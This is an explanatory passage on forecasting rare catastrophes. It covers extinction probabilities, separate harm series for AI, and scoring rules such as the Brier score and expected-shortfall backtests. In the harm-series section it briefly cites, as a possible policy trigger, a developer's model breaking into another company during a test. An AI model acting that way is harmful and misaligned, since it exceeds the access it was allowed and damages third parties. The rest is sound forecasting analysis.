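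When forecasters add up the chances of separate scenarios, the total leaves out catastrophes nobody has imagined, which makes it too low, and may count nearly the same catastrophe twice, which makes it too high. Small errors in the individual estimates also add up. If underwriters give each of 100 separate scenarios a yearly chance of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one happening within 25 years is 22%. If every estimate is ten times too high, the true chance is 2.5%.

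### Extinction as a separate outcome

All the methods so far allow for recovery, or at least for life to continue at a lower level, but extinction is an absorbing state, meaning it cannot be reversed. A forecast should therefore give extinction its own probability and make every other figure conditional on survival.

For example, suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction within 25 years, and a 59% chance of at least one economic disaster if humanity survives. The full forecast is then a 5% chance of extinction, a 56% chance of survival with at least one disaster, and a 39% chance of survival without any. On a chart, the forecaster could draw the range of incomes for the surviving futures and, beside it, a bar showing the share of futures that end in extinction.

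If a forecaster averaged extinction into the projected path, a reader might reasonably mistake the resulting dip for a recession. Plotting extinction as a 100% drawdown would be no better, because people reading a drawdown panel tend to look for the recovery.

The forecaster also has to say whether the danger continues. If a 5% risk over 25 years comes from a single transition that humanity might not survive, the risk over 100 years is still 5%. If the same risk returns every 25 years, it adds up to 19% over a century. The two forecasts are identical until 2050 but imply very different policies afterwards.

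Forecasting extinction separately makes its probability visible but no more accurate, because the estimate still comes from judgment, and experts' judgments differ widely. The three-part forecast can also mislead if disasters raise the chance of extinction, because a forecaster then can't estimate the parts separately and multiply them.

### Separate series for harm

A capability series doesn't measure harm, so forecasters have to track harm separately. For AI, they might track serious security incidents, deaths, financial losses, jobs lost in particular occupations and failures on safety tests. Each series needs a fixed definition and, where possible, an accompanying measure of AI use. Trout and colleagues attempt something like this in an appendix that compares an index of incidents with an index of usage.

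Plotting these series under the capability curve, with the same dates, is better than combining them. Suppose a capability index rises from 100 to 1,000 while a safety index falls from 100 to 20. A chart of their average would rise from 100 to 510, showing a fivefold improvement.

Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks instead of only extending trends, and clear triggers for reconsidering plans. Their example triggers include an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are capability thresholds. Governments could add thresholds for harm, such as a second case in which a developer's model breaks into another company during a test.

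Some evidence suggests that collecting data on harms helps prevent them. According to Trout and colleagues, pooled data on medical malpractice claims led to better practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. For AI, they recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation safety.

These series can also mislead. When a new reporting rule takes effect, recorded incidents jump even if AI has not become more dangerous. A developer that knows which failures count may concentrate on preventing those and neglect others. A series for known harms will miss a new kind of harm until someone starts counting it.

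### How to score a forecast of something rare

One year's outcome can't show whether a forecast of a 3.5% chance of disaster that year was wrong. Such forecasts can only be judged over many cases, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities in the long run, but with rare events that can take decades. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 3.5% each year, and one forecaster correctly says so while another always says zero. In a year without a disaster, the second scores a perfect 0 and the first scores 0.0012. The first forecaster moves ahead only when a disaster happens. There is a 41% chance that none happens in 25 years, in which case the forecaster who always says zero would still be ranked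 first.

A logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave disaster zero probability receives an infinite penalty when the first one occurs. But the score can't make up for the lack of evidence in quiet years. Suppose the true yearly chance of disaster is 3.5%, and one forecaster says 3.5% while another says 1.7%. On average, it takes about 400 years of data from one country before the evidence favours the better forecast by 20 to 1. Forty countries could supply that much data in ten years if their disasters were independent, but world wars and global depressions affect many countries at once. Distinguishing a yearly risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 takes thousands of years of data.

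Percentile forecasts such as growth-at-risk give more feedback because every quarter tests them. Growth should be below the 5% line in about 5% of quarters. But Adrian and colleagues tested only 92 quarterly forecasts. Growth would be below a correct line in about five of those quarters, and in about nine if the true chance were 10% instead of 5%. Even with that faulty line, there would be about a one in eleven chance of seeing five or fewer such quarters, and a higher chance if bad quarters cluster.

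Expected shortfall is harder to score. No scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of it alone, because identifying the worst 5% of outcomes requires knowing where the 5% line is. Forecasters have to submit both the line and the expected shortfall and receive a joint score, as Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026) explain in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*. They also show that standard tests can often reject the best possible forecast if it comes from a model with many predictors, because errors in estimating the model look like errors in the forecast. They designed a test that removes most of this effect.

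When applied to the G7 economies, the new test found evidence that recent growth alone is not enough to predict bad outcomes in the United States, even though a standard procedure for choosing predictors had found no financial variable worth adding. This gives some support to the growth-at-risk approach, and it is a warning that a model chosen for its accuracy can leave out information about the worst cases. The correction didn't always make the models look better. For Canada, it changed the result in either direction, depending on which weakness was being tested.

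For AI catastrophes, the best available substitute is to score the same forecasters on smaller, nearer events, such as the number of serious incidents next year or the size of the largest loss. The scores would reveal badly overconfident forecasters, but they wouldn't show who is right about extinction. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

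### Objections to all this

Many of these practices require someone to guess numbers. A forecast of "22%" looks more scientific than a forecast of "possible", even if both come from the same guess. The risk of misleading readers is greatest when a calculation hides the guess. In the 100 scenarios, for example, a table of precise losses might rest on probabilities that nobody could defend. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving a range and stating which figures come from counting past events and which from judgment.

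If a forecast leaves out the probability, however, planners will often treat the risk as zero, which is also a guess. A rough range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of that loss is above one in 10,000. If reasonable estimates run from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the safeguard is worth buying anywhere in that range. If they run from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, it may or may not be worth buying, and giving only a single figure from the middle of the range would hide that uncertainty.

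The other objection is that constant attention to disaster can obscure a correct trend. In the 25-year example, output ends above its starting level 94% of the time, even though every loss is permanent. Someone who predicted a disaster within the next five years would be wrong 84% of the time. The Italian models that kept overstating the chance of recession could have led a government to hold back useful investment. In AI, a planner who spent 2026 worrying only about a collapse in investment might have missed that METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which matters for almost any plan, including safety plans.

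This is a good reason to keep the trend in the forecast and to treat upside and downside risks the same way. It is also a reason to state probabilities rather than give unquantified warnings. At a 3.5% yearly risk, there is a 49% chance of 20 years without a disaster. People who had heard an unquantified warning every year would probably have stopped listening by then, but those told the risk was 3.5% would have no reason to be surprised.
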